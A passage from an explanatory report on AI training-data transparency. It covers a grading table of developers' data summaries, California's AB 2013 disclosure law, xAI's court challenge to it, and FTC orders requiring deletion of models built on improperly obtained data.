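| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
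| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

The best grades went mostly to developers of open models, who had less to hide. The grades measure how informative a summary is, so a false one could still score well. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the duty, has launched tools for complaints and whistleblowers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). These tools might help expose a false summary.

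California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires a "high-level summary" of training data covering 12 topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether it used synthetic data. The statute doesn't expressly require the developer to name the model that generated the synthetic data. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025), for example, discloses the use of "synthetic distilled data". OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* describes broad categories such as public data, partners' data and information from users. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) notes that an illustrator might learn of a dataset to investigate, but the law doesn't require a searchable list of works.

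Elon Musk's company xAI has sued to block even California's law requiring summaries of training data. It argues that the law unconstitutionally compels speech and takes trade secrets without compensation, and that a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he treated the summaries as information that helps customers choose between products, and states have more freedom to require that kind of disclosure. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* reports that he found xAI's trade secret claims too general but did not rule out a better-supported one.

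The appeal judges seemed sceptical of xAI at a hearing on 18 November (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*), but they had not ruled by 28 November. xAI's worry about rivals would be a stronger argument against a law that required enough detail for owners to check individual works. AB 2013 is vaguer, which makes it easier to defend in court but less useful to those owners.

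### Orders to delete a model

If an investigation proves that a company used data unlawfully, a regulator can try to make the company delete the model as well as the data. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, first used this remedy in 2019, according to the law article *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* reports that Everalbum, a photo app company, later had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed from its users' photos and videos. Mintz (2024) quotes an FTC official who called such orders a "significant part" of the agency's AI enforcement.

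CyberScoop noted in 2023 that the remedy could in principle also apply to a language model trained on improperly obtained data, but no such order is publicly known. One likely reason is that Everalbum's own customers had entrusted it with their data, whereas the owners of crawled pages usually have no such relationship with the developer. Deleting a general model because of a tiny part of its training data would also be a drastic penalty and would harm customers who had done nothing wrong.

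The FTC's policy has changed too. Deletion was common in privacy settlements under its previous chair, Lina Khan. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* reports that a later settlement with the dating companies OkCupid and Match required none. Mark Meador, an FTC commissioner, said the same day that all options remained available but "the remedy needs to actually solve the problem". Mondaq's *The FTC Walks Back Its Rytr Enforcement Action* reports that the agency also withdrew an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service, because possible misuse without evidence of fraud or real harm didn't justify the order.

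Like the export order to Anthropic, a deletion order can't recall parameters that other people have already downloaded.
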